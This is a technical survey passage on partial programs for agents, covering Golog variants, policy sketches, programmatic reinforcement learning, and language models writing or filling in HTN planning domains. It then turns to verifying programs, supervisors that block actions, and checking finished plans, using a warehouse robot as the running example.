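Boutilier and colleagues used DTGolog on a real robot that delivered mail in their office building. The program had the robot repeatedly choose someone with mail waiting whom it had not yet tried, go to their office, and come back. Only the choice of person was left open. People might be out, and each delivery had its own priority and deadline. With the same program, the robot would visit a high-priority person first if that person was likely to be in, but start with someone else if that person was likely to be out.

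| Program | Planning time | Chance of completing the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 people | about 1 second | 94% |
| 4 people | about 9 seconds | 93% |
| 5 people | about 6 minutes | 88% |

With a program that allowed any action, the interpreter could look only seven steps ahead in about a minute, barely enough to serve one person. The five-person problem needed about 30 steps and would have had more than 2.7 billion states. The more restrictive program made it solvable, but planning time still grew by a factor of about 40 from four people to five. That program also prevented the robot from serving two neighbouring offices in one trip, which Boutilier and colleagues considered an acceptable loss.

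Tests have a weaker effect in DTGolog than in the programs that guarantee success. Suppose the delivery program ends by checking that the box is intact, and an unwrapped box has a 5% chance of breaking. In the nondeterministic version of Golog, the agent has to wrap the box, because otherwise the check might fail. In DTGolog, wrapping has a 100% chance of passing the check and a value of −2, while skipping it has a 95% chance and a value of −1.5. The implementation rejects an option that is certain to fail if another might succeed, but otherwise compares only values. It therefore skips the wrapping, and one run in twenty fails the final check. An author who wants the check to be binding has to remove the option to skip or increase the penalty for failure.

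### Naming the subtasks without defining them

All these programs spell out at least some of the steps inside their subroutines. Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine proposed something much lighter in 2017, which they called policy sketches. (Bonet and Geffner's later policy sketches are different, because their rules describe the progress that a planner should make.) In Andreas and colleagues' version, the author only lists the names of a task's subtasks in order. For a warehouse, two such sketches might be:

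```
deliver a vase:   fetch, wrap, bring home
deliver a brick:  fetch, bring home
```

"Fetch" has no definition, and the agent receives no reward for completing it. Each name stands for a separate neural network, which selects actions and determines when to pass control to the next network. Tasks that use the same name share its network, and the networks learn together from the reward for completing whole tasks.

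The names get their meaning from being shared across sketches. If the robot only ever delivered vases, the "fetch" network could learn to do the whole job, making the other two redundant. That would stop working if "fetch" also appeared in many other sketches, because its behaviour would have to be useful in all of them. An author can write such a sketch in seconds, but it restricts the robot much less than an ALisp program does. The "wrap" network will learn whatever earns reward at that point in the sequence, which might not involve any wrapping if the penalty for breakages is small enough.

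### Learning the structure of the program

Reward can also determine the program's structure. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022), the programmer supplies a grammar instead of a partial program. The grammar allows a program to be either a simple controller or an if-else statement that uses a controller when a condition holds and another program otherwise. This resembles syntax-guided synthesis, except that the program has to earn reward in trial runs instead of satisfying a formula on every input.

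Qiu and Zhu blend all the possible structures, up to a certain depth, into one large program with an adjustable weight for each grammar rule. Trying each structure separately would be too slow, since training just one can take millions of steps. The learner alternates between improving the numbers inside the program and improving the weights, then keeps the structure with the highest weights and trains its numbers further. Many earlier methods first trained a neural network and then looked for a program that imitated it, but the program often performed much worse than the network.

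To make this work, they also replace the sharp "if" with a gradual one:

output = p × (output of the "then" part) + (1 − p) × (output of the "else" part)

Here p rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the condition goes from clearly false to clearly true. A small change to a number in the condition now causes a small change in behaviour, so the learner can work out which way to adjust that number.

One of the learned programs steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze to one of three goals. It has three branches, the first of which combines 95% of a skill for walking up with 5% of a skill for walking left. Qiu and Zhu call such programs highly interpretable. The branches are easy to read, but each condition is a weighted sum of six quantities, and Qiu and Zhu had to plot where in the maze each one was active to explain what it did. The skills are neural networks that they trained beforehand.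 The gradual "if" also makes the program less suitable as a constraint, because a branch whose condition is false can still slightly influence the action, whereas an ALisp agent can never take an option that its program leaves out.

Rewarding a robot for getting closer to the goal doesn't solve a maze where it has to go around a long wall. Qiu and Zhu therefore draw a coarse grid over the maze and state that each skill moves the robot by at most one square in each direction. A constraint solver finds a route through the grid, and the robot learns how to combine its skills to follow it. The grid and movement rules amount to a small action theory, which the programmer has to write by hand.

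## What changes when a language model writes the program or makes its choices?

A language model can write a partial program or make the choices that the program leaves open. It can write the actions and methods, suggest steps that the author left out, estimate which options look promising, or produce the result of a step while the program runs. It will sometimes make mistakes in each of these roles, and the harm they do depends on what checks its output.

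### Writing the domain

Writing methods for a task network is slow. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) introduces L2HP, a library for having a language model write them. The model reads a task description in plain English and fills in a template. A parser turns the template into planning files, and a planner then looks for a plan. The model can write either an ordinary planning domain in PDDL or a hierarchical one in HDDL, which extends PDDL with compound tasks and methods.

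They compared the two on 2,270 problems from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems in plain English. They used only one model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| How far the model's output got | Without a hierarchy (PDDL) | With a hierarchy (HDDL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the parser could read it | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
| the planner could load it | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| the planner found a plan | 401 (18%) | 17 (0.75%) |

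The model followed the template about equally well for PDDL and HDDL, but the planner could load 61% of the readable PDDL domains and only 3% of the readable HDDL ones.

The comparison puts task networks at a disadvantage, because PlanBench describes the actions, the initial state and the goal, but not the methods. The model mostly had to translate these descriptions into PDDL, while for HDDL it also had to invent a hierarchy and restate the goal as a task. It had one attempt at each problem and received no error messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also old by now, so these figures are better read as a baseline than as a measure of what models can do today.

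A valid domain that describes the wrong task is worse than one the planner can't load, which does little harm. Suppose the model leaves out the fact that dropping an unwrapped box can break it, and writes a delivery method without wrapping. The planner will find a plan that is correct according to this domain but breaks real boxes. Puerta-Merino and colleagues give a similar example in which a method for moving a block to the table omits the step that takes it off the block below. The planner can still find a plan, which is why the last row of the table counts plans found rather than tasks solved.

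When a language model writes the domain, the planner guarantees only that the plan fits that domain, so someone still has to check the domain against the real world. Comparing the plan with a known correct one isn't enough, because a correct domain may lead to a different plan that works equally well, and a wrong domain may lead to the right plan by coincidence.

Dividing the work into smaller pieces may help. In *Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*, Jacopin and Takahashi generate task networks for agents that use software tools. The domain for such an agent needs actions and methods, plus instructions for passing data from one tool to the next. They argue that a single prompt mixes up planning structure and data passing, so their system handles them in separate passes, much as a compiler does.

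A language model can also repair a domain that a person has written. Lutalo and Bercher start with a totally ordered task network that is missing some actions, and a plan that the network should allow. They convert the methods into grammar rules, and a language model inserts actions until the rules can generate the plan. This repair problem is NP-complete, so software can quickly check a proposed repair. But the check covers only the given plan, so a repair that passes could also allow plans that the person who wrote the domain would reject.

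Language models have also been used in work related to Golog. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) applies them to producing a simpler, higher-level version of a planning domain, with the situation calculus and ConGolog as formal background. In this version, a single action such as "deliver b" can stand for a whole program of detailed actions.

If a model wrote that program, the Golog interpreter would still return only executions of it that are legal under the action theory. A missing line would show up as an unwanted execution or no execution. An error in the action theory is harder to notice. If a model wrote the axiom for Broken and left out the clause about dropping, the interpreter could prove that every delivery ends with an intact box.

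### Supplying a missing method

In *ChatHTN*, people write the domain and the language model helps only when their methods run out. Each compound task comes with a list of effects that it should achieve, such as "the package is at its destination". The planner works through the tasks in order, as SHOP does, and handles a compound task like this:

1. Try each written method that applies in the current state.
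2. If none of them leads to a plan, send ChatGPT the task, its effects, the current state and the available actions, and ask for a breakdown into steps. Then ask it to rewrite the answer as a list of actions in the planner's notation.
3. Simulate those actions one at a time, and reject the proposal if any of them is impossible.
4. Check that the task's effects now hold, and reject the proposal if they don't.

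For the last step, the planner adds a "verifier task" after each compound task it breaks down. This is an action that changes nothing and has the compound task's effects as its precondition. It works in the same way as the inspection at the end of the warehouse network.

The planner also verifies the results of methods that people wrote. Its designers had expected those methods to be reliable, but they stopped being reliable once ChatGPT's steps left the world in states that the methods' author hadn't foreseen.

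*ChatHTN* includes a proof that the planner is sound, meaning that whenever it returns a plan, the effects of each compound task hold in the simulated world when that task ends. This guarantee holds however bad the model's suggestions are, but only if the action theory and initial state are right, and it covers only the effects the author has listed. If the only effect listed for "deliver b" is that b is at the home shelf, ChatGPT can suggest carrying it there unwrapped, and the check will pass even though b is broken. The check also runs only when a task ends, so the steps for delivering b2 could later move b1 somewhere else.

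This kind of soundness doesn't require the plan to follow the written methods. Suppose the author deletes the "plain" method so that the robot wraps every box, but then the wrapping runs out. The "wrapped" method fails, so the planner asks ChatGPT, which may suggest delivering the box without wrapping. If the box is sturdy, the suggestion passes every check. As with task insertion, deleting a method no longer forbids a behaviour, so the author would have to require wrapping in the action theory.

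The tests covered one problem in each of three domains: moving packages, tidying a house, and finding survivors with a drone. The designers removed individual methods, or all the methods for one task, and gave the planner five attempts. It found a plan every time, but sometimes needed four or five attempts when a method for the top-level task was missing. The designers also made each problem unsolvable by removing a necessary condition, and the planner correctly returned no plan. These tests support the soundness claim but are too small to show how often the planner would succeed on harder problems.

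### Keeping what the model supplied

This planner has to query ChatGPT again each time it reaches the same gap. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends the planner to turn a successful suggestion into a new method.

Suppose ChatGPT suggests the five steps for wrapping and delivering b1 from shelf s1, and the suggestion passes the checks. The learner starts from the desired effects, "b1 is home and intact", and uses regression to find what had to be true at the start, such as the robot's hand being empty and b1 being intact and on s1. It then replaces the particular objects with variables, which gives a method for any intact box on any shelf, whereas a stored copy of ChatGPT's answer would help only with b1 on s1.

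Xu and Muñoz-Avila removed one method at a time from two complete domains and ran ten random problems, three times each. The learner consistently reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, and the planner solved as many problems as before, sometimes more. Each call may return a wrong answer, so making fewer calls gives the planner fewer chances to fail. It also makes the planner faster, since a call takes several seconds and applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

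Success rates were low when the method for the top-level task was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan, which in the package domain had about 50 to 80 actions. The experiments used GPT-4-turbo, and a current model might handle such plans better.

The learned methods contain only primitive actions, so they can't use recursion. If ChatGPT shows the planner how to rescue two survivors, the learner produces a method for rescuing exactly two. A person would write a method that rescues one survivor and then repeats the task, which works for any number.

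Regression guarantees that a learned method achieves the task's effects whenever its preconditions hold, provided the action theory is correct. But learning also makes a gap in the list of effects more harmful. If the list omits "b is intact", an unwrapped delivery passes the check and becomes a method, and the robot can then break one box after another without calling the model again. Xu and Muñoz-Avila deleted the learned methods after each problem. An author who wanted to keep them could read each one first, as they would a colleague's method.

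### Guiding the search

A safer use of a language model is to have it write the planner's heuristic. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) gave each model a domain description, two example problems and a sample heuristic from a different domain, and had it write several short Python programs that estimate how many actions are still needed. They ran these candidates on the domain's smallest problem and kept the one that found a plan with the least search.

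In one domain, hoists and lorries move crates between stacks. A heuristic written by Claude Opus 4.6 uses each crate's position and adds four actions for every crate on top of it, since a hoist has to lift each of these out of the way, load it, unload it and put it down. A standard heuristic called TDG bases its estimate on the method with the fewest actions for each task. Here, that is the method for a crate already in the right place, so TDG's estimate is often much too low.

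Meneguzzi and colleagues tested the heuristics in PyTRICH, a planner written in Python, on 180 totally ordered problems from seven domains. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| Planner and heuristic | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| PyTRICH with landmark counting, a standard heuristic | 130 |
| PyTRICH with TDG | 132 |
| PyTRICH with generated heuristics, one model and search algorithm per domain fixed in advance | 143 |
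| PyTRICH with generated heuristics, best model and algorithm in hindsight | 155 |
| PANDA with each of four standard heuristics | 134, 146, 148 and 153 |

The generated heuristics clearly helped PyTRICH. The comparison with PANDA is less favourable than it looks, because PyTRICH's total of 155 depends on picking the best model after seeing the results. If we also pick the best of PANDA's four heuristics for each domain, PANDA solves at least 157. The 143 also involves some hindsight, because it counts a problem as solved if PyTRICH solved it with any of the chosen model's candidate heuristics. But part of PANDA's lead comes from the planner rather than the heuristics. In the Robot domain, PyTRICH solved 11 of 20 problems whichever heuristic it used, while PANDA solved all 20.

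The benefit was greatest where the methods left many choices open. In the Barman domain, search with the best generated heuristic typically examined about one-fiftieth as many networks as search with TDG. In the Towers domain, at most one method applies in any state, so there is no choice for a heuristic to guide.

A bad heuristic can't make the planner produce an invalid plan, because it only changes the order of the search. The planner creates every new network by applying one of the domain's methods, and checks that each action is possible. PyTRICH also never discards a network because of its heuristic estimate, even if the estimate is infinite. A wrong estimate can therefore make the planner search thousands of useless networks and run out of time, but it can't add a step that no method contains.

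The heuristic influences which valid plan the planner finds first. The plain method for delivering a box takes four actions and the wrapped one takes five, so an accurate count of the remaining actions favours the plain method. If the author has forgotten the final inspection, the planner may return the plan that breaks the box. The guarantee also assumes that the generated code only computes a number, although the code is an ordinary Python program running inside the planner.

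### Filling in the steps of a program

In the systems above, a planner checks the model's work against an action theory. Many programs that use language models have no action theory. Instead, a programmer writes the sequence of steps in an ordinary language such as Python, and some steps call a model to translate a passage, write code or judge an answer. Each call may produce a good or poor result.

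Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025), in *EnCompass*, treat these calls as angelic choices. (Solar-Lezama is also the author of Sketch.) The programmer writes the program as though the model always gave good answers, and marks the places where it might not. The library then searches for an execution in which the answers did turn out well. In outline, a program that translates code from Java to Python looks like this:

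```
for each function in the Java file:
    branch point
    translate the function             (language model)
    score: does the result compile?
    branch point
    run a unit test
    score: the test result
```

At each branch point, the library saves the current place in the program and the values of all its variables. To explore an alternative, it copies a saved state and runs the program from there to the next branch point. The model will probably answer differently this time, so the execution takes a new path. The search uses the scores to choose which paths to continue.

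Unlike a choice point in Golog, which has a fixed set of options, a branch point has whatever options the model produces. The search therefore can't establish that every option fails, and can only keep requesting new answers until it reaches a limit that the programmer sets.

The same program can run with different search strategies. Suppose it has three steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. With 24 calls, we could run the whole program eight times and keep the best run, which gives a 66% chance of a run with no mistakes. Or we could try each step eight times and keep the best result before moving on, which raises the chance to 99%. Both figures assume that we can reliably score which results are good.

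Retrying each step commits to one result per step, a weakness it shares with the separate Σ searches in Golog. A translation that passes its own test may still cause problems in a later file. Beam search is a compromise that keeps several partial executions and tries several continuations of each.

Li and colleagues compared six combinations of these strategies on a Java repository of 622 lines. Beam search over both files and individual methods did best, although its lead over beam search on files alone could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The combined search also beat the two simpler strategies overall on four larger repositories at about the same cost, $13.50 to $39 per run. Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* reports that beam search raised the program's accuracy from 15% to 40% on several repositories.

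The accuracy figures are best read with some caution. The repositories had few tests of their own, so the language model wrote the test inputs and the code to run them. The score was the share of these tests on which the Java and Python versions gave the same output. Li and colleagues also put branch points before the calls that write the tests, so a search for the highest score may favour an easy test as well as a good translation.

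The saving in programming effort is easier to establish. Adding this search to the translation program took 75 new lines with EnCompass and 423 without it. In ordinary Python, the programmer has to split the program into separate states and track its variables by hand, which makes the original sequence of steps hard to recognise.

If the model makes a mistake, the written program still determines which steps run and in what order, so the translator will still process every file and test every function. But a score only ranks the executions, so if all of them are bad, the search can return the least bad one, whereas Golog's final test would reject them all.

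The library also restores only the program's own variables when it returns to a branch point. It does not restore files, so Li and colleagues used Git, a version-control system, to keep the attempts from overwriting one another. A robot that breaks a box cannot undo the damage in a similar way. This kind of search therefore suits steps that the program can repeat or undo, and it would need a simulation for other steps.

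### Choosing an action directly

An agent programming language is for writing agents that hold beliefs about the world and follow plans to reach their goals. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) adds language models to one of these languages, ASTRA. In one example, a noughts-and-crosses player, the written program handles the turns and communicates with the game server, and leaves open only which square to play.

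They first filled this gap with a simple rule, "take the first free square", and then with a language model, GPT-4o mini. The model consistently lost to the rule and sometimes chose a square that was already taken. Gemini 1.5 Flash was no better.

Collier and colleagues then added a second call in which the model judged its own move. The model sometimes rejected a move that would have stopped the opponent from winning, and sometimes rejected every move and got stuck. In a third version, the model first decided whether it was in danger of losing, and the program then asked it either to defend or to attack. At one point this version consistently beat the simple rule, but it was losing again when they ran it on a later day.

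These are small models from 2024, and a current one would presumably play much better. A better model would choose occupied squares less often but could still do so, because the program requested a row and a column, and a reply could contain any pair of numbers. If the program instead listed the empty squares, as an ALisp program would, and requested one of them, it could discard any other reply. Illegal moves would then be impossible, though the model could still play badly.

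### Fixed workflows and agents that choose their next step

The noughts-and-crosses player and the translation program are what Li and colleagues call "program-in-control" agents, in which code determines the sequence of steps. In an "LLM-in-control" agent, the model decides which tool to use next and when to stop.

Another of Collier and colleagues' examples is a workflow that plans a trip by calling four assistants in a fixed order. The first drafts a plan, the second suggests local activities, the third gives advice about the language, and the last combines everything into an itinerary. The assistants are all the same language model with different instructions. The model can write a poor itinerary, but it can't skip the language advice or book a hotel, because the program doesn't include those options.

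A language-model agent that chooses its own next step resembles the most open Golog program, "do any action until the goal holds". But Golog's interpreter can use the action theory to look ahead before it commits to an action, while the model relies on its own judgement. Golog also formally tests whether the goal holds, while the model often decides for itself that it has finished. If the model errs, the only remaining limits are the tools it can use and any checks built into them.

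Letting a model choose the steps is useful when nobody can list them in advance. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 guide by Anthropic, which recommends starting with a single call to a model and adding structure only if that isn't enough. Known subtasks can go into a predefined workflow. If each step depends on the results of earlier ones, the model can divide up the work itself or choose each action in turn.

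Ge and colleagues also illustrate a practical drawback of this freedom with Anthropic's research assistant, in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents and combines their findings. Users complained that the assistant missed information that was easy to find. Until the developers began recording what the agents did in each run, they couldn't tell whether the agents had written poor queries, picked poor sources or run into faulty tools. In a fixed workflow, they would at least have known which steps the system was supposed to take.

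A symbolic planner can also decide the order of steps. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues examine using such a planner to coordinate several agents based on language models, and demonstrate it on travel planning. The order can vary between requests, but it must be consistent with a written model of what each agent needs and produces. The planner still assumes without checking that each agent has done what that model describes.

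### Procedures that exist only as text

An author can also describe the whole procedure in plain English in the model's prompt and leave the model to follow it. This takes the least effort, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. The instruction "Always wrap a box before you drop it" makes wrapping more likely, whereas deleting a task network's method for dropping unwrapped boxes rules that option out.

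Two of the studies above indicate how often models depart from written instructions. Puerta-Merino and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a template to fill in, and in more than 60% of cases the parser couldn't read the result. Meneguzzi and colleagues told their models exactly what form the heuristic should take. Of the 928 programs they wrote, 286 required an input at a point where the planner doesn't provide one. Another 81 passed the initial check but solved no problems, most often because they misread how the planner stores the state, which the prompt had explained. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no working heuristic in five of the six domains where they were tried.

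These failures concern the form of an answer, so they don't show how reliably a model would follow a long operating procedure. A model might do better with steps that resemble ordinary human instructions, or worse when the procedure has many exceptions. In both studies, software caught most of the mistakes before they affected a plan. A procedure written only as text has no such check unless its author adds one in code, such as a controller that keeps the gripper closed while the box is unwrapped.

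## How can a partial program and its executions be checked?

Checking a partial program can mean at least four things:

| Task | Question |
| --- | --- |
| program verification | Does every execution that the program permits have a certain property? |
| supervision | Which actions must a supervisor block, while the program runs, to enforce a rule? |
| plan verification | Could the author's methods have produced this finished plan? |
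| abstraction | Does a conclusion about a high-level program also hold for the detailed program that carries it out? |

### Proving a property of every execution

Verification covers every execution a partial program permits, so the result holds no matter who or what makes the open choices. Synthesis can succeed even when the program permits bad executions, as long as the synthesiser finds a strategy that avoids them.

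Researchers did early proofs about Golog programs by hand, according to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024). Claßen and Lakemeyer automated many of these proofs in *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs* (2008). They were interested in programs for robots that work indefinitely. The relation Do is no use for such programs because it describes only how an execution ends. Their logic can express that a property holds throughout every run of a program, or throughout at least one.

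Here is a warehouse program that never ends, with the moves between shelves left out:

```
repeat forever:
    choose a box b and pick it up
    choose: wrap b, or leave it unwrapped
    drop b
```

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Ours is "no box is ever broken". Suppose all the boxes start intact and unwrapped, and an unwrapped box always breaks when the robot drops it.

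The method looks for a violation by labelling the program's graph with formulas and regressing them in rounds, as the synthesis procedure for unlimited objects does. Here each label describes the states from which some run could break a box. It starts as "some box is broken", and each round adds to it.

| Place in the program | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about to pick up a box | some box is broken | some box is broken, or the robot can pick up an unwrapped box |
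| holding b, about to wrap or drop it | some box is broken, or b is unwrapped | no change |
| has wrapped b, about to drop it | some box is broken, or b is unwrapped | no change |

The program starts in the first row, and the robot can pick up an unwrapped box, so some run breaks a box. Labels can only become broader in later rounds, so we already know the property fails.

Suppose the author deletes the option to leave b unwrapped. The middle label no longer gains "or b is unwrapped", because the only next action is to wrap b. The first label therefore stays at "some box is broken", and nothing changes in round 2. No box is broken at the start, so the property holds for every run, however long.

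Claßen and Lakemeyer check whether a coffee robot that takes requests from a queue can run forever without serving anyone. With room for two requests in the queue, the labels stop changing after five rounds. They show that such a run exists, provided the queue is empty at the start and the robot hasn't just selected a request. In that run, nobody ever asks for coffee. Requests could come from any of infinitely many people, but the labels only need to distinguish an empty queue, one request and a full queue. Claßen and Lakemeyer also say that the robot eventually selects every request, but that property is outside the part of the logic that their algorithm can check.

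### When the check is sure to finish

As with synthesis for unlimited objects, the method's answer is correct if it stops, but it may run forever. This is because the labels may never stop changing, and because the method has to test whether two labels are equivalent, which is undecidable in first-order logic. Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues guarantee that it stops by imposing three restrictions (*Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, 2014). Two are the limits on variables and on choices of object that Hofmann and Claßen later used for synthesis. The third is that the effects of actions must be either context-free, meaning they don't depend on any fluent, or local, meaning an action changes only objects it names.

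All three are necessary. For example, a program that can pick from infinitely many objects can use them as the cells of a Turing machine's tape. Verifying it would then require deciding whether an arbitrary computation halts.

The warehouse almost satisfies the restriction on effects. Whether drop(b) breaks b depends on whether b is wrapped, so the effect isn't context-free, but it is local because the action names b. However, move(s) isn't local, because it also moves any box the robot is holding without naming that box.

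*Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions* (Zarrieß and Claßen, 2016) allows effects like this if the dependencies between fluents contain no cycle. In the warehouse program, the boxes that a move relocates depend on what the robot is holding, but the box it holds after a pick-up doesn't depend on where the boxes are. With a listed set of boxes and shelves, the program therefore belongs to a class for which verification is always possible.

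The undecidability proof uses circles to build counters. It represents a counter by marking one object in an endless chain, and adding 1 moves the mark to the next object. This is a circle of length one, because the mark's new position depends on its old one. A program with two such counters can simulate any computer.

Another option is to limit how many objects the fluents describe at any one time. Claßen and colleagues point out that whether a theory obeys such a limit is itself undecidable in general, whereas one can check their own restrictions by reading the axioms and the program. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, verifying DTGolog programs, which include probabilities, is also decidable if the theory has no circular dependencies.

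Verification can expose a gap in a program that looks sensible. Claßen and colleagues check a program for a robot that repeatedly chooses a room, collects its dirty dishes and returns to the kitchen. They find that a dish that is dirty at the start could stay dirty forever, because nothing in the program requires the robot to visit every room.

### Restricting a program while it runs

If a program fails such a check, its author can rewrite it, or leave it unchanged and block the bad executions as they arise. McIlraith's *Modeling and Programming Devices and Web Agents* makes a similar distinction for programs that control devices such as power plants. She says that properties such as safety can be verified, or enforced when the computer generates the sequence of actions.

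*On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) describes a supervisor that blocks some of an agent's actions. One program describes what the agent might do, and another describes what the supervisor is meant to allow. After each action, the supervisor determines which actions the agent may do next, and the agent chooses among them, whereas a strategy would leave it no choice.

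If the supervisor can block every action, it only has to keep the agent to runs that both programs allow and that can still be completed. The task is harder when some actions are uncontrollable, meaning that the supervisor can't block them. Whether an action is controllable may depend on the situation. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a babysitter who can keep a child indoors but, once the child is out in a wet garden, can't keep the child clean.

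Suppose the warehouse has a conveyor belt, and a box may slip while the robot is holding it:

```
send b1 by conveyor  |  ( pick up b1 ; ( put b1 down | b1 slips ) )
```

The slip is uncontrollable and everything else is controllable. The rule is that b1 must never slip.

| Complete run | Allowed by the rule? |
| --- | --- |
| send b1 by conveyor | yes |
| pick up b1, put b1 down | yes |
| pick up b1, b1 slips | no |

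Picking up b1 breaks no rule, and one of the runs that begin with it is acceptable. But once the robot has picked up the box, the supervisor can't prevent a slip, so it has to block the pick-up, which leaves only the conveyor. An example in the paper has the same structure but uses abstract actions. If the program had no conveyor option, the supervisor would have to block everything.

To define this precisely, let E be a set of complete runs that a supervisor might allow. E is controllable if it satisfies this condition:

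```
for every beginning r of a run in E, and every uncontrollable action u:
    if the agent's program can do u after r and still finish,
    then r followed by u is also the beginning of a run in E
```

The set containing only "pick up, put down" isn't controllable, because a slip could follow the pick-up and no run in the set begins with a pick-up and then a slip. Adding the run with the slip would make the set controllable but break the rule.

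The maximally permissive supervisor allows the largest controllable set of runs that obeys the rule. Exactly one such set always exists, though it may be empty. The union of two controllable sets is also controllable, because any beginning of a run in the union comes from one of the two sets, which already contains the uncontrollable continuations. The union of all the controllable sets that obey the rule is therefore the largest such set.

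A maximally permissive supervisor can still be strict. In another of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly uses an object, repairs it if it breaks, and eventually discards it. The rule is that no object may break more than once. If breakages are uncontrollable, the agent may use an object as often as it likes until it breaks, but must discard it right after the first repair, since any further use could break it again. They also consider relaxing the rule so that it no longer restricts uncontrollable actions, but the supervisor would then be useless in this example because the agent could do everything it could do before.

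The maximally permissive supervisor may allow an infinite set of runs that no program of this kind can describe. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore compute its decisions during execution. Before allowing a controllable action, the supervisor checks every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could immediately follow it.

This isn't enough to prevent the agent from getting stuck. Suppose the robot has to carry the box between picking it up and putting it down, and the box can slip only after it has been carried. Nothing uncontrollable can directly follow the pick-up, so the supervisor allows it. The supervisor then has to block the carrying, which leaves the robot stuck holding the box. Putting the supervised program inside Golog's search operator, Σ, solves this, because the robot then picks up a box only if it can finish the program.

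As with synthesised strategies, the guarantee covers only the uncontrollable actions that the author has included.

### Checking a finished plan

Sometimes we already have a plan, perhaps from a language model or an untested planner, and want to check whether it follows from a task network. In classical planning, a computer can check a plan by simulating it and testing whether the final state meets the goal. With a task network, there must also be a choice of methods that produces exactly the plan's actions, and the plan doesn't show which methods were used.

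If someone supplies the choice of methods, it is quick to check. Finding it can be hard, and the problem is NP-complete in general. A packing puzzle shows why. Suppose customers have asked for these bundles of boxes:

| Bundle | Boxes |
| --- | --- |
| A | b1, b2 |
| B | b1, b4 |
| C | b2, b3, b5 |
| D | b3, b6 |
| E | b6 |

The initial network has one compound task for each bundle, with no ordering constraints between tasks. Each task has two methods, one that dispatches every box in the bundle and one that does nothing. The plan dispatches boxes b1 to b6 once each. To verify it, we have to find a set of bundles that together contain each box exactly once.

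Only B contains b4, so we need B. That rules out A, which also contains b1, so b2 has to come from C. C also covers b3, which rules out D, so b6 comes from E. The plan is valid, using bundles B, C and E.

This small case is easy, but the general puzzle, exact cover, is NP-complete. Any exact cover puzzle can be written as a task network in this way, so plan verification is at least as hard. The example needs no recursion, and its actions need no preconditions or effects.

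In *More than a Name?*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues prove that verification is still at most NP-complete when compound tasks have their own preconditions and effects. Finding a plan remains undecidable in this setting.

### Reading a plan like a sentence

Methods resemble grammar rules, so a verifier can work like a parser, which finds the grammatical structure of a sentence. It starts with the actions and groups them into larger and larger tasks:

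1. Record each action in the plan as a task that covers only itself.
2. Look for a method whose subtasks have all been found, in an order the method allows, with no action covered twice.
3. Record the method's compound task, along with all the actions it covers.
4. Repeat until nothing new turns up. Accept the plan if the tasks in the initial network can together cover every action exactly once, in an allowed order.

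The verifier also simulates the plan to check that each action is possible. It must handle methods with no subtasks separately, because they add no actions to the plan.

For example, given the gate-patrol plan "open, open, close, close", the parser first recognises the middle two actions as a patrol. It then recognises the whole plan as "open, patrol, close", which is also a patrol.

If every method is totally ordered, each task covers an unbroken stretch of the plan. A plan with 100 actions has only 5,050 stretches, so the parser can keep a table of which tasks could have produced each one. If longer methods are split into pairs of subtasks, filling in the table takes polynomial time. Planning with totally ordered methods and unrestricted recursion is EXPTIME-complete, so verifying a plan is far easier than finding one.

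With partially ordered methods, a task's actions may not be consecutive in the plan. In the earlier plan that left b1 on the wrong shelf, the first delivery consists of actions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the second of actions 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The parser must therefore track sets of actions instead of stretches, and 100 actions have about 10³⁰ subsets. It needs to store only the sets it builds, but their number still grows exponentially in the worst case.

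A verifier like this would accept the plan that left b1 on the wrong shelf, because it follows the methods, which don't mention the goal. But it would reject the plan in which the robot breaks a box, wraps it and delivers the pieces, because five of the seven actions form a delivery and the other two belong to no task. It would also reject a language model's steps that fit none of the author's methods, even if they achieved the right effects. An author can therefore let an unreliable planner propose plans and still require them to follow the written methods.

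The methods may also be wrong, and some mistakes can be detected before planning. Bercher and colleagues survey rules that connect a compound task's stated preconditions and effects to its methods. The weakest rule they consider requires each stated effect to be an effect of at least one subtask, and treats preconditions similarly. If the stated effects of deliver(b) include b being wrapped, the "plain" method breaks this rule. A method that satisfies the rule could still be wrong, because a later subtask might undo the effect.

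### Carrying a conclusion down to the details

It is easier to reason about ten deliveries than about the 50 moves, pick-ups, wraps and drops that carry them out, but a proof about the deliveries is useful only if it also holds for the detailed actions. In 2017, Bita Banihashemi, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance proposed a way to guarantee this for action theories in the situation calculus, and published a longer journal version in 2025.

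The author writes two action theories and a mapping between them. Each high-level action maps to a program over the detailed actions, and each high-level fluent maps to a formula over the detailed fluents. For the warehouse, the mapping could be:

| High level | Detailed level |
| --- | --- |
| the action deliver(b) | move to b's shelf; pick up b; wrap b; move home; drop b |
| the fluent Home(b) | b is at the home shelf, intact, and not in the robot's hand |

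The high-level theory says that deliver(b) is possible exactly when Home(b) is false, and that it makes Home(b) true and changes nothing else. This theory is a sound abstraction if three conditions hold:

- Whatever it says about the initial state is true of the detailed initial state, after translation.
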